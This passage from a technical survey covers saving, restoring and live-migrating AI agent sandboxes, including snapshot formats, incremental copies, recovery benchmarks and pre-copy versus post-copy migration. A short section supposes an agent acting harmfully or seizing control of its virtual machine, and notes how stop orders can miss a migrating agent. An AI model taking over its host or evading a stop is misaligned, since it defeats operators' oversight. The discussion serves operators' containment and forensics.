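A copy may also be reported as finished before it is safely stored. When Firecracker completes a snapshot, the guest's disk writes have reached the host's file system, but the host may still hold them in its own memory, so a power failure could lose them. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer, describes a disk-saving command that returns before the upload to cloud storage has finished. This lets the agent continue working, but the operator should keep the original until the upload is complete.

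### gVisor snapshots and the state of Kubernetes

gVisor is a kernel written as an ordinary program. When a program in the sandbox opens a file or starts a process, gVisor handles the request instead of passing it straight to the host's kernel. It therefore has its own records of the sandbox's processes, memory and open files, and it can write them out directly. CRIU has to piece the same information together from outside.

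Google offers this in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Google announced the feature on 11 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts new open-source AI tools, GKE Pod Snapshots* (2025). A Pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together. GKE saves the Pod's memory, registers, open files, root file system and temporary volumes, and uploads them to Google's storage service. An operator can trigger a snapshot from outside, or the program can signal that it is ready for one.

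Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* lists persistent volumes, the storage that Kubernetes keeps after a Pod is gone, among the things GKE leaves out. If the price script keeps its history on such a volume, a restore combines the script's memory from noon with whatever the volume contains now. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Pod snapshots* describes a smaller omission that is easier to miss. Mounting a configuration file in the usual way can turn its whole directory into an external mount, and any changes the agent made there are then lost. GKE skips these files and saves the rest, whereas CRIU would fail if it couldn't handle something it had to save.

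Operators also need to check which snapshot GKE restores. By default, it picks the newest one that matches the new Pod's namespace (a named section of the cluster) and configuration. Snapshots of two agents created from the same template can both match, so one agent could be restored with the other's memory. Google Cloud's guide *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* avoids this by grouping snapshots under a label specific to each sandbox.

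If the operator names a snapshot that is missing or not ready, GKE starts the program from scratch, according to Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot*. The Pod would look healthy but wouldn't contain the agent's work. The example code in Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* checks a value that shows whether the sandbox came from a snapshot, and operators would be wise to do the same.

Agent Sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes project for running agents' sandboxes. Its basic functions don't depend on Google, but its snapshot feature, which saves and restores memory, relies on resource types specific to Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). Only the project's Python library supports them. Google's guide requires GKE version 1.35.3-gke.1234000 or later and gVisor, and the feature doesn't work with microVM sandboxes.

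In 2022, Kubernetes added a way to save a single container using CRIU, but its developers intended it for forensic analysis and didn't include a restore command. An operator on another company's Kubernetes service therefore can't use Agent Sandbox's snapshot feature to save an agent's memory and has to set up saving at a lower level.

### Saving only what has changed

Copying all of a sandbox's memory and disk for every snapshot is slow, and most of the data is usually unchanged. An *incremental snapshot* contains only what has changed since an earlier one.

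An incremental snapshot of memory requires keeping track of dirty pages, the blocks of memory that programs have written to since the last copy, and saves only those. A virtual machine with 4 GiB of memory has about a million pages of 4 KiB each. If the agent has changed 50,000 of them, the snapshot needs about 200 MB instead of 4 GiB. CRIU shortens the freeze in the same way. It makes one or more preliminary copies, letting the program run in between, and in the final freeze it copies only the pages that have changed since the last one.

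A Firecracker incremental snapshot can't start a machine by itself. The operator has to merge each one into the full snapshot, in the order Firecracker made them, and use the state file from the last. If one file in the chain is missing or damaged, the later ones are of little use. Code published by Omukk for a sandbox system limits the chain to ten snapshots, then takes a new full one. Firecracker can also write the changes directly onto the earlier memory file, which avoids the merge but destroys the earlier restore point.

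Tracking dirty pages takes some processor time while the machine runs. *Use mincore(2) to create diff snapshots without dirty page tracking* (roypat, 2025) proposed that Firecracker instead save every page present in the host's memory. The snapshot files are larger because they include pages that the guest only read. The method also works only if the host doesn't swap memory to disk, since the snapshot would miss any swapped-out pages.

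Disks allow larger savings because many sandboxes start from the same image. A *copy-on-write* disk shares its blocks with the original image and makes a private copy of a block only when the sandbox writes to it. Cortex divides its disks into 16 MiB chunks and gives each chunk a name computed from its contents, so it needs to store identical chunks only once. A saved disk is then a list of chunk names. If an agent has changed 20 chunks of a 128 GiB disk, the snapshot adds at most 320 MiB. Large chunks keep the list short, but changing a single byte means saving a new 16 MiB chunk.

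### Loading memory as the program uses it

The operator's software can also load the processor and device state and let the sandbox run before all its memory has arrived. When a program tries to use a page of memory that isn't there yet, the processor raises a *page fault*, which stops the program until the system has fetched the page. Linux can handle these faults itself or pass them to another program, which can fetch the page from wherever the operator keeps it, including another machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Userfaultfd* describes the interface for passing faults to another program.

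By default, Firecracker reads pages from the memory file when the guest needs them and keeps new writes separately, so several machines can share one file. QEMU's *Fast Snapshot Load* describes a similar method. GKE restores the gVisor kernel first, which typically takes a few seconds, and then loads the application's memory in the background, giving priority to pages the program is waiting for.

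Cortex also uses page faults to share memory between running sandboxes. If a page is unchanged from the original image, every sandbox on the host uses the same physical copy. Otherwise Cortex fetches the sandbox's own version. It loads 512 KiB at a time because the program will probably need neighbouring pages soon.

With this method, the sandbox starts quickly, but its programs may stall repeatedly while they wait for pages, so an operator should measure restore time until the agent can do useful work. The memory file also has to stay available and unchanged as long as the restored Firecracker machine runs. Editing it corrupts the guest's memory.

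### What the destination must provide

Programs often check which special instructions the processor supports only when they start, and choose their fastest code accordingly. A restored program doesn't check again, so on an older processor it may run an unsupported instruction and crash, even though it would have worked if started fresh on the same machine.

Firecracker requires the destination host to offer the guest the same processor features as the original host. Operators can prepare for this by starting the guest with a CPU template, a setting that hides some features from it. One template lets a guest that started on a newer Intel processor continue on an older one, but its programs can't use the hidden features even on the newer processor.

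Firecracker's documentation also cautions against moving snapshots between host kernel versions, because the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines can represent their state differently from one version to another. Firecracker 1.16.0 supports three host kernel series, 5.10, 6.1 and 6.18, so an operator can easily have hosts running different versions.

For a sandbox without a GPU, the main requirements and omissions are these:

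| | CRIU | Firecracker | gVisor on GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Same architecture, with the features the program uses | Same features as the guest had before | Same machine series |
| System software | Linux kernel with the functions CRIU needs | Compatible snapshot format, preferably the same host kernel | Same gVisor version |
| Files and settings | Same program and data files at the expected paths | Matching disk at its original path | Same container image and main Pod settings |
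| Left out or refused | File contents, most outside connections, most hardware devices | Disk contents, which the operator copies; machines whose disks use a separate host program (vhost-user) | Persistent volumes and other external storage |

Snapshots that include memory are poor long-term archives because software upgrades can make them unusable. Firecracker's *Drop versionize support, substitute with serde* (2024) changed the file format and made every snapshot from version 1.6.0 or earlier unusable with the new software. On GKE, an upgrade that changes the gVisor version also makes older full snapshots unusable, unless the operator keeps some machines on the old version. GKE can also save only the root file system and restore it on a different type of machine, but the agent's programs then have to start again.

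## How much of an agent's state must be saved, and at what cost

Copying memory is usually the slowest part of a snapshot and the part most likely to stop working after a software upgrade, so operators have good reason to leave memory out if an agent can continue without it. They must also choose how often to save. A snapshot after every turn loses the least work in a crash, but if each agent finishes a turn every few seconds, a host running a hundred agents would have to take many snapshots every second.

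### Restoring the chat, the files or nothing

Wu and colleagues also tested two other ways of recovering in the experiment where they crashed 50 tasks partway through and resumed them from the chat history. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs whose results are checked by test programs inside the sandbox. The researchers compared the methods by replay, feeding the harness the model's recorded replies from an uninterrupted run, and with a live model that could react to what it found.

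| Restored after the crash | Solved on replay | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 6% | 28% |
| Chat history and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (restart the task) | 100% | 100% |

Restarting always worked, but at the median it took 1.81 times as long as an uninterrupted run on replay and 1.55 times as long with a live model.

When only the chat history is restored, a live model does better than replaying recorded replies because it can redo some of the lost work, such as reinstalling a missing package. A replay continues as if the package were still installed.

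With the files also restored, the live model does worse than replay. Suppose the workshop agent's price script died in the crash, but the remaining steps need only the prices it had already saved. A replay finishes the job without checking on the script. A live model may detect that the script is gone, start a second one that writes over the first one's unfinished output, and spoil a file that a later step reads. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to corrective actions like these, which take the sandbox further from the state the task needs. The explanation is plausible, but the gap is only 24 tasks against 17, so some of it may be due to chance.

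Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe *Belayer*, a system for recovering from faults while training agents. In one example, they injected an out-of-memory error into a coding task. The model mistook the error for a problem with the task itself, changed its next step to deal with it, and did not find the real bug.

### When files are enough

Wu and colleagues then tested replay on a larger scale, with 100 tasks for each of three agents. With chat and files restored, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recovered on only 28% of its Terminal-Bench tasks, and another agent, iFlow-cli, on 42%. A third agent recovered on every task in SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects. SWE-bench scores are based only on the final patch, and its tasks rarely leave a program running that a later step depends on. Restoring the chat history without the files was enough for only 9% of the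 SWE-bench tasks.

Saving files can also be enough if the operator restricts what the agent may do. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to training coding models. Its harness waits for each command to finish and forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. The system saves the disk and the conversation after every turn. To restore a turn, it boots a fresh microVM from the saved disk, without copying memory. When an attempt fails, the system returns to an earlier turn and tries a different continuation. This works well for fixing bugs, but the workshop's agent couldn't run its price script under such a rule.

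The saved conversation has to match the saved files and programs, just as saved memory has to match the disk. Zhou and colleagues point out that none of the usual tools saves all three. Git, for example, preserves committed source code but not installed packages. An operator who combines several tools therefore has to take all the copies between commands and store them with the conversation as it stood then. SPROUT saves only between turns because the remaining commands are already fixed partway through a turn, so there is no conversation that matches the files at that point and from which the agent could continue.

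### The cost of saving everything after every turn

File snapshots are fast. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every ZFS snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, even after the sandbox had changed 100 MB of data or created a thousand small files.

Copying processes takes far longer, and the time grows with the amount of memory and the number of sandboxes saving at once. On a host with fast local disks, 16 simultaneous CRIU copies of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 copies of 1 GB each took 47 seconds, or about 1.4 GB a second for the whole host. In the Terminal-Bench recordings, the median turn lasted 3.34 seconds, and 100 sandboxes that saved after every turn would need about 17 snapshots a second. A typical agent harness occupies about 185 MB before its tools use any memory, so full copies of the harness alone would require writing roughly 3 GB a second, more than twice the rate in the 64-copy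 test.

The following task times, in seconds, are for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. The agents in the last two columns each suffered one crash.

| Sandboxes on the host | No crash, no snapshots | Full snapshot every turn | Restart after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 476 | 201 |

Saving everything added almost no overhead with 16 sandboxes, but with 96 it made tasks take 3.78 times as long. At that load, the operator would have done much better to take no snapshots and restart whatever crashed. A test on a lightly loaded machine can therefore greatly understate how much snapshots will slow tasks in production.

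*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes another way of training agents from intermediate states, reports an overhead of only about 4%. Each snapshot of its SWE-bench sandboxes took 1.9 seconds and an average run lasted 182 seconds, so 4% corresponds to about four snapshots per run. Saving after each of 100 turns would add more than three minutes unless the agent could keep working during the snapshots.

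### How Crab decides what to save

Crab reduces this cost by saving only what has changed, and by doing so while the agent is waiting for the model. Most turns only read files or print information. The difficulty is knowing which ones. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings, and a command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or starts a server. Crab therefore looks at what each turn did to the sandbox:

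1. A proxy passes messages between the harness and the model server. When the harness sends its next request, the commands from the last reply have finished, and Crab treats this as the end of the turn.
2. The proxy logs the request and forwards it immediately, so the model can start on its reply.
3. An inspector on the host checks what has changed since the last snapshot. It follows file changes through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also checks whether processes have started or ended, and whether surviving ones have written to their memory.
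4. Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither.
5. If the model's reply arrives before the snapshot is complete, the proxy holds the reply back and moves the snapshot to a priority queue.
6. Crab makes the new version available for restores only when all its parts are complete. If only the files changed, it combines the new file snapshot with the latest process snapshot.

The inspector ignores processes that end before the turn does, since a later restore doesn't need them. Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found that the inspector missed no change that mattered. It reported 609 file changes when there were 575, but each false alarm only caused an unnecessary file snapshot.

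Crab skipped the snapshot on 87% of Claude Code's turns. Another 5% needed only the files saved, and 8% needed a full snapshot. It skipped the snapshot on 70% of turns for iFlow-cli and 75% for the SWE-bench agent. It would skip fewer if a busy program were running in the background. The workshop's price script, for example, writes to its memory every time it wakes, so any turn in which it wakes would need a process snapshot.

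Crab recovered correctly on every task, and even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted runs without snapshots. With 96 sandboxes, Claude Code's tasks took 127 seconds instead of 126. Most snapshots took about a tenth of a second, and those that included processes took nearly a second. The model typically took two to four seconds to reply, so snapshots could finish in that time and the agent rarely had to wait. Faster models would leave less time for this. When Wu and colleagues cut the model's reply time to as little as a fifth, waiting for snapshots became a noticeable part of the task time.

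Holding the reply limits the loss from a crash to the turn in progress. To reduce waiting, Belayer estimates how long the model's reply will take and saves only if the work a snapshot could rescue is worth the likely delay. The agent may therefore have to repeat several turns after a crash.

Crab also moved sandboxes to new hosts when the cloud provider took machines back. In a test with 60 seconds' notice, saving a sandbox and restoring it on another host took a median of 0.71 seconds, not counting the time to obtain the new host.

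### A harness that is behind its files

When Crab checks whether processes have changed, it ignores a harness running inside the sandbox. The harness keeps adding to the conversation, so its memory changes on nearly every turn, and tracking it would force a full snapshot each time. Crab saves the harness's memory only when some other process has changed.

The newest version can therefore combine files from turn 3 with a harness from turn 2. Suppose the workshop's agent added a line to orders.csv in turn 3. After a restore, the line is in the file, but the harness has no record of adding it. The harness sends its turn-2 request again, and the model's new reply would probably add the line a second time.

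The proxy prevents this with its log. When a request repeats one in the log, the proxy returns a substitute reply based on the old one, without contacting the model. It does this until the harness's state matches the files, and none of the old commands run again.

If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it survives the crash, but the crash may have interrupted a command. Crab logs each command before passing it on and reruns any unfinished one in the restored sandbox. This is safe for the files, which have gone back to their state at the end of the previous turn, but a command that had already charged the workshop for parts could charge it again.

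### Rolling back by copying a frozen process

Recovery from a crash needs one restore, but some agents return to earlier states repeatedly. In a *tree search*, an agent tries several continuations from one state, scores the results and returns to the most promising. The searches in *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) averaged 26 snapshots and 28 restores each. At that rate, restoring has to be as fast as saving, particularly because the agent can't begin its next attempt until the restore is complete.

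DeltaBox stores files in layers. To save them, it makes the current top layer read-only and adds an empty one above it for later changes. To restore an earlier state, it switches back to that state's layers, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

DeltaBox snapshots memory with *fork*, the Linux call that duplicates a process. The two processes share memory copy-on-write, so the call is quick. After each action, the agent's process forks, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the file layers and forks the template. The new process continues from just after the snapshot. DeltaBox also makes an ordinary CRIU copy in the background, because templates exist only in the virtual machine's memory and would be lost in a crash.

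In the latest version of the paper, DeltaBox takes an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save an agent's state, all of it while the agent waits for the model, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore it. (An earlier version gave about 14 and 5 milliseconds.) On the same server, the open-source software of the sandbox company E2B took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 to restore, and another system, CubeSandbox, took 0.84 and 0.64. Over whole searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time the model and the agent's actions needed, while E2B added 64 to 86%.

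This comparison somewhat overstates DeltaBox's advantage. E2B's snapshots stopped the agent, while DeltaBox did most of its saving during the model's reply, so part of the gap comes from timing rather than the copying method. E2B and CubeSandbox also save a whole virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox restores the agent's process and the files in the task's repository, but not the virtual machine's kernel or files elsewhere on its disk. A rollback would therefore not undo a change the agent made to a system setting outside the repository.

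Forking duplicates only the thread that calls it, so DeltaBox needs the agent's process to have a single thread when it forks, and it moves network connections to the model into a separate program. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox falls back on CRIU. Dong and colleagues wrote between 500 and 2,200 lines of code to connect DeltaBox to each of several agent systems, whereas Crab only has to sit between the harness and the model. Templates also take up memory. In one search, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 snapshots, so DeltaBox can limit the number of templates and use slower CRIU copies for the rest.

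Restoring an earlier snapshot can also make the next one larger for an operator who uses CRIU. Linux marks all the memory of a restored process as changed, so the next incremental copy saves all of it. The operator's software can avoid this by clearing the marks just before the process starts running, when its memory still matches the saved copy.

An agent could also use rollback to clean up after its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues examined a recorded run in which an agent was stuck for about three minutes because a process it couldn't kill was occupying a network port. They calculated from the recording that replacing all the agent's cleanup attempts with one-second rollbacks would have shortened the run from 434 seconds to 307. This assumes that the agent would have known when to ask for a rollback and which snapshot to choose.

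After such a rollback, the model should usually keep its memory of the failed attempt, or it may make the same mistake again. The harness can leave the conversation as it is and add a note that the files and programs have gone back to an earlier state. In crash recovery, by contrast, the conversation has to match the files.

### Rollbacks and forks that involve outside services

Neither Crab nor DeltaBox undoes changes an agent makes to a remote database. An operator can extend the snapshot to cover some of these changes by sending the agent's database requests through a proxy that records how to reverse each change. The snapshot then consists of the processes, the files and a position in the proxy's log. To keep these three consistent, the operator's software waits for requests in progress to finish, freezes the sandbox and blocks new requests until it has saved everything. A rollback stops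 the sandbox, reverses the database changes made since the snapshot, from newest to oldest, and then restores the files and processes.

Forks are harder because both copies would write to the same database, even though their sandboxes have separate files and memory. Reversing one copy's changes could then damage the other's work. If the database can create separate branches of its data, each copy can use its own branch. Otherwise the operator has to deny the new copy access to the database.

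### Misbehaving agents and snapshots as evidence

Crab's perfect score comes from tasks that the agents could already solve, with one random crash in each and recorded replies from the model. This is a sensible way to measure recovery from faults, because an agent's own failures would obscure the result. The newest snapshot is normally the best one to restore after a crash, but if the agent has done something harmful, that snapshot may contain the harm. Crab keeps earlier versions, but the operator has to work out which one is clean.

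The inspector's accuracy figures come from one agent doing ordinary work, so they don't show how it would perform with hostile software in the sandbox. DeltaBox has a further weakness because its snapshot program runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent. An operator who suspects an agent has gained control of that machine should take the snapshot from the hypervisor.

Crab's shortcuts also make its snapshots incomplete as evidence. The copy of the harness's memory may be many turns old, and it may lack instructions, keys or partial results that the harness held when the operator stopped it. Crab also doesn't preserve a file that the agent created and deleted within one turn. The proxy's log fills some of these gaps, since it records every exchange with the model and is kept outside the sandbox. But an investigator who needs the harness's memory has to save it separately, before anyone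 restarts or destroys the sandbox. If the agent is frozen, a full copy can take a minute without delaying its next turn.

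## Moving a virtual machine while it runs

An operator who has to clear a host for repairs can save a sandbox's state and restore it on another host, but the agent's programs can't run in the meantime. Live migration shortens the interruption by copying most of the memory while the programs run. It moves a whole virtual machine, called the *guest*, from a source host to a destination host.

Migration methods trade off downtime against total migration time. Downtime is the period when neither the old nor the new copy is running. Total migration time is the period from the start of the move until the operator can switch off the source host.

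### Stop and copy

The simplest method is to pause the guest, send everything and start it on the destination. Downtime then nearly equals total migration time, and both grow with the guest's memory. A guest with 16 GB of memory stops for 6.4 seconds on a link that carries 2.5 GB a second.

The source host keeps the complete, paused guest until the destination has a full copy. If the link or the destination fails before then, the hypervisor resumes the guest on the source. If the source fails, the running state is lost, as it would be without a migration.

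Six seconds is too long for a busy database, but many agent sandboxes are smaller. At the same rate, a sandbox with 1 GB of memory takes 0.4 seconds to send, much less than an agent usually waits for the model's reply. *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of migration methods, also considers stop and copy viable for interactive applications if the downtime is shorter than the application's timeout. An operator with small sandboxes may not need a more elaborate method.

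### Pre-copy

Pre-copy does for a whole guest what CRIU's preliminary copies do for a process, and sends most of the memory before the stop. Clark, Fraser and colleagues (2005), in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines*, described a version for the Xen hypervisor that works as follows:

1. The source asks the destination to reserve enough memory and other resources. If it can't, the guest simply stays where it is.
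2. The hypervisor sends every page of memory while the guest runs, and records which pages the guest changes in the meantime.
3. It sends the changed pages again, records the new changes, and repeats this for several rounds.
4. When little is left, or further rounds no longer help, it pauses the guest and sends the remaining pages and the processor state.
5. The destination confirms that it has a complete copy, the source gives up its own, and the destination starts the guest.

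To find the changed pages, Xen made all of the guest's memory read-only at the start of each round. The guest's first write to a page then caused a fault, and Xen recorded the page as dirty and allowed the write. Later writes to that page in the same round caused no faults.

Clark and colleagues tested their system on two servers with a gigabit network. The last program in the table, which they wrote to defeat the method, constantly writes to half of the guest's memory.

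| Program in the guest | Memory | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Quake 3 game server with six players | 64 MB | 60 ms |
| Web server sending one file to 100 clients | 800 MB | 165 ms |
| SPECweb99, a demanding web server benchmark | 800 MB | 210 ms |
| Program that constantly writes to 256 MB | 512 MB | 3.5 s |

The players didn't notice the move, but keeping the stops short made the migration long. For the web server, the researchers limited the first round to 100 megabits a second to leave room for the server's own traffic. That round lasted 62 seconds, and the server's output still fell from about 870 to 765 megabits a second.

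Pre-copy is low-risk as well as fast, because if the link or the destination fails during the live rounds, the guest keeps running on the source and the operator loses only the copying done so far.

### How quickly the rounds shrink

A simple model shows when pre-copy works. Let *M* be the guest's memory, *R* the rate at which the link carries data, and *D* the rate at which the guest dirties memory. The first round sends *M* and takes *M*/*R* seconds. In that time the guest dirties *D* × *M*/*R*, which is the same as *M*(*D*/*R*), so this is what the second round has to send. The second round is shorter by the factor *D*/*R*, and the guest dirties correspondingly less during it. After *n* live rounds, the data left to send is

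*M*(*D*/*R*)ⁿ

The rounds shrink only if *D* is smaller than *R*. Suppose that the guest from the earlier example dirties 0.5 GB a second, so that each round is a fifth as long as the one before:

| Round | Data sent | Time | Dirty data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 6.4 s | 3.2 GB |
| 2 | 3.2 GB | 1.28 s | 640 MB |
| 3 | 640 MB | 0.26 s | 128 MB |
| 4 | 128 MB | 0.05 s | 25.6 MB |
| Guest stopped | 25.6 MB | 0.01 s | None |

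The guest stops for about 10 milliseconds instead of 6.4 seconds, but the migration takes about 8 seconds and sends 20 GB instead of 16 GB.

The result depends heavily on *D*. If the guest dirtied 2 GB a second, four rounds would leave 6.6 GB, which takes 2.6 seconds to send. Getting down to about 25 MB would take 29 rounds, 32 seconds and 80 GB of traffic. At 3 GB a second, the guest could dirty all of its memory during the first round, leaving the operator with as much to send as at the start.

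The model assumes constant rates and that the guest never writes to the same page twice in a round, but real programs write to some pages repeatedly. A page needs resending only once per round however often it changes, so a long round leaves less to resend than the formula predicts. But the busiest pages are dirty again after a very short round, so later rounds shrink more slowly. In the SPECweb99 test, for example, the first round sent 676.8 MB and left 126.7 MB to resend, or 19%. The second round, at a similarly low rate, left 39 MB, or 31% of what it had sent.

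The model also leaves out fixed delays, such as the time taken to pause the virtual processors, save the devices' state and start the guest again. In the SPECweb99 test, sending the last 18.2 MB took 201 milliseconds and resuming the guest took another 9. On a fast link these delays can exceed the time spent sending memory, so the 10 milliseconds in the example is a minimum.

### Guests that write too fast

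An agent that compiles a large program or loads a data set can dirty memory quickly for several minutes. The operator can wait and try again, since the same guest may be easy to move once the job finishes. If the host has to be empty soon, the operator can force the migration to end in several ways.

The bluntest is to pause the guest and send the rest. For a guest with 8 GB of memory on an idle 10-gigabit link, this means about 6 seconds of downtime in the worst case, according to *Analysis of techniques for ensuring migration completion with KVM* (2016). (KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.)

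Another way is to slow the guest so that it dirties less memory. QEMU's auto-converge feature starts by taking away 20% of the guest's processor time, then takes away another 10% each time two rounds bring too little progress. If the dirty rate falls in proportion, a guest that dirtied 3 GB a second would drop to 2.4 GB a second after the first cut. That is just below the link's 2.5 GB a second, so each round would still leave 96% as much memory to copy as the one before. After three more cuts, the guest would run at half speed and dirty 1.5 GB a second, and each round would leave 60% as much.

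Auto-converge slows every program in the guest, including those that only read memory. QEMU's *Dirty limit* describes a more selective method, added in version 8.1, that measures how fast each virtual processor dirties memory and makes only those over the limit sleep. Clark and colleagues similarly tried suspending individual processes after 40 write faults, but that required code inside the guest's kernel and could have stopped an important service.

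The operator can also send less data for each dirty page. oVirt's *XBZRLE and Auto-Convergence* describes a method that sends only the differences from the destination's copy of the page. This helps when a program changes a few bytes per page, but not when it rewrites whole pages.

For most agents, a pause of a few seconds is better than minutes at half speed, because users seldom notice a three-second stop in an hour-long job. The exception is an agent with open connections to services that time out quickly.

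### Post-copy

Post-copy reverses the order. The hypervisor pauses the guest, sends the state of its processors and devices, and starts the guest on the destination before most of its memory has arrived. When the guest touches a missing page, the resulting page fault stops it until the source has sent that page. The source sends the other pages in the background.

The downtime therefore doesn't depend on how much memory the guest has or how fast it writes. Because the source has stopped, its pages can't change, so each one is sent only once after the switch. In the example, the move would take 6.4 seconds or slightly more and send about 16 GB.

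As with a snapshot that loads on demand, the guest starts quickly but may run slowly at first. Large pages make this worse. According to QEMU's *Postcopy*, 2 MB pages work well, but a 1 GB page takes about a second to cross a 10-gigabit link, and the program that needs it can't continue until the whole page arrives.

Several techniques reduce these delays. *Seamless Transitions* cites Hines and Gopalan (2009) for early variants of post-copy. In one, the source pushes pages without waiting for a request, and in another, called pre-paging, the system guesses which pages the guest will need next. In a third, dynamic self-ballooning, the guest returns unused memory to the hypervisor so the source doesn't have to send it. QEMU uses a simple form of pre-paging. When a request arrives, the source jumps to the requested page and continues sending from there, so the neighbouring pages also arrive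 early. Since version 8.0, QEMU can also send urgently needed pages over a separate channel so they don't wait behind the others.

A slow or unreliable link makes post-copy much worse. *Migration as a Steady-State Execution Primitive* (2026) tested both methods on a small program runtime that had to move between satellites. With post-copy, fetching memory over the link between the satellites led to a sustained loss of about 75% of network packets. Pre-copy took more than 10 seconds, and the satellites had only about 15 seconds to complete a move. Data centre links are far better, but moving a guest between distant sites could cause similar problems.

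Post-copy is also riskier. Once the guest has run on the destination, its newest state is there but its remaining memory is still on the source, so if either host fails, the running guest is lost. If only the link fails, QEMU pauses the migration, and an administrator can set up a new connection and continue. Meanwhile, the guest keeps running until it needs a missing page. An operator who wants to stop an agent partway through a post-copy migration therefore has to pause the guest on the destination rather than rely on cutting the link.

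The methods compare as follows for the guest with 16 GB of memory:

| | Stop and copy | Pre-copy | Post-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 6.4 s | About 10 ms plus fixed costs | Fixed costs |
| Total time | 6.4 s | About 8 s | 6.4 s or slightly more |
| Data sent | 16 GB | 20 GB | 16 GB |
| Source fails midway | Running state lost | Running state lost | Running state lost |
| Destination fails midway | Guest resumes on source | Guest keeps running on source | Running state lost |
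| Link fails midway | Guest resumes on source | Guest keeps running on source | Guest stalls at missing pages until reconnection |

Operators can also combine the two live methods. QEMU always starts with pre-copy, and the operator can switch to post-copy at any time, for example if the rounds have not shrunk enough after a minute. Most of the memory is then already on the destination, so the guest runs into fewer missing pages.

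*Seamless Transitions* says that almost no real system uses post-copy, because it is less reliable. That claim may be too strong today, since the work it cites dates from 2018 and QEMU's developers have kept improving the feature. But the concern about reliability is sound. Oracle's *First principles eliminating VM downtime with OCI's live migration* gives availability as a reason the company chose pre-copy for its own cloud.

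### The handover to a single running copy

In both pre-copy and stop and copy, each host briefly holds a complete, paused copy of the guest. The operator's software must make sure that only one copy ever continues. If the workshop's agent moved just before it confirmed its purchase order and both copies then ran, each would send the confirmation, using the same network address and the same keys. If they shared a disk, their writes would also soon damage the file system.

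Clark and colleagues prevent this with an exchange of messages in which the destination reports that it has received everything and the source acknowledges the report. Until then, the source's copy is the primary one, and the source resumes it if anything goes wrong. Once the source sends the acknowledgement, it permanently gives up its copy, and the destination may start the guest.

If the acknowledgement is lost, the source has already given up the guest but the destination is still waiting for permission to start it, so neither copy runs until the operator's software or an administrator finds out what happened. This is better than letting both copies run, because an idle guest only delays the work, whereas two running copies can do irreversible harm. If the source resumed the guest after a few seconds without a reply, both copies could end up running, because the destination might have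 already started its own.

Even after the source has stopped, a write it sent to a network disk just before the pause may arrive after newer writes from the destination. Oracle guards against this with *fencing*, in which the storage system drops any late writes from the source once the disk has accepted a write from the destination.

The handover can also cause an operator's attempt to freeze an agent to fail. If a stop order reaches the source host just after the handover, the source can correctly report that the guest isn't running there, while the agent continues on the destination. The software that issues stop orders has to track migrations in progress, and should either cancel them first or check both hosts.

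### Moving the disk as well

Many data centres keep disks on separate storage servers, so the operator can often leave the data where it is and connect the disk to the destination. Oracle makes this connection while the guest is still running on the source, to avoid a delay later.

A disk inside the source host has to move with the guest. The hypervisor can copy it the same way as memory, sending all of it once and then the blocks that have changed. Most programs write to disk much more slowly than to memory, so the rounds shrink quickly, but the first one can be very long. A 200 GB disk would take 80 seconds on the link in the example. Instead, the hypervisor can mirror the disk, sending every new write to both hosts until the guest moves. Either way, it has to finish the last writes after pausing the guest so that the disk matches the memory.

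Clark and colleagues used network storage in their tests and suggested mirroring for local disks. They also thought copy-on-write disks would make migration easier, because the source only has to send the changes if the destination already has the original image. If a sandbox on a disk like Cortex's had changed 20 chunks, or 320 MiB, sending them would take about an eighth of a second.

### Current practice in large clouds

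By 2018, one large cloud provider was performing more than a million migrations a month, with a median downtime of 50 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 300 milliseconds. Oracle says migrations in its own cloud pause the virtual machine for tens of milliseconds. It reserves network bandwidth on every host for migrations and cancels a migration if copying the memory takes too long. Before releasing new versions, its engineers cause faults at every stage to check that the guest survives.

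Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* divides a migration into three stages. During the "source brownout", the guest runs on the source while the hypervisor copies its memory, so this is pre-copy. The "blackout" is the downtime, which is typically much less than a second. During the "target brownout", the guest runs on the destination. The source never runs the guest again, but it may be needed for a while to forward network packets that still arrive at the old location.

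Google Cloud also notifies the guest before a migration so that programs can prepare. The migration doesn't require the guest's cooperation, but an agent with access to these notices could learn of it in advance. Google Cloud also moves guests off hosts that show early signs of a hardware fault. If a host fails completely before the move, the guest restarts elsewhere and the contents of its memory are lost.

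Scheduling migrations is a substantial problem because each one needs free capacity on another host, and many at once can congest the network. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) describes software at the cloud company Akamai that plans when to update each host and where to move its guests. Akamai needed it because updating hosts in fixed batches affected customers unevenly and took a lot of manual work.

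### Devices that block a migration

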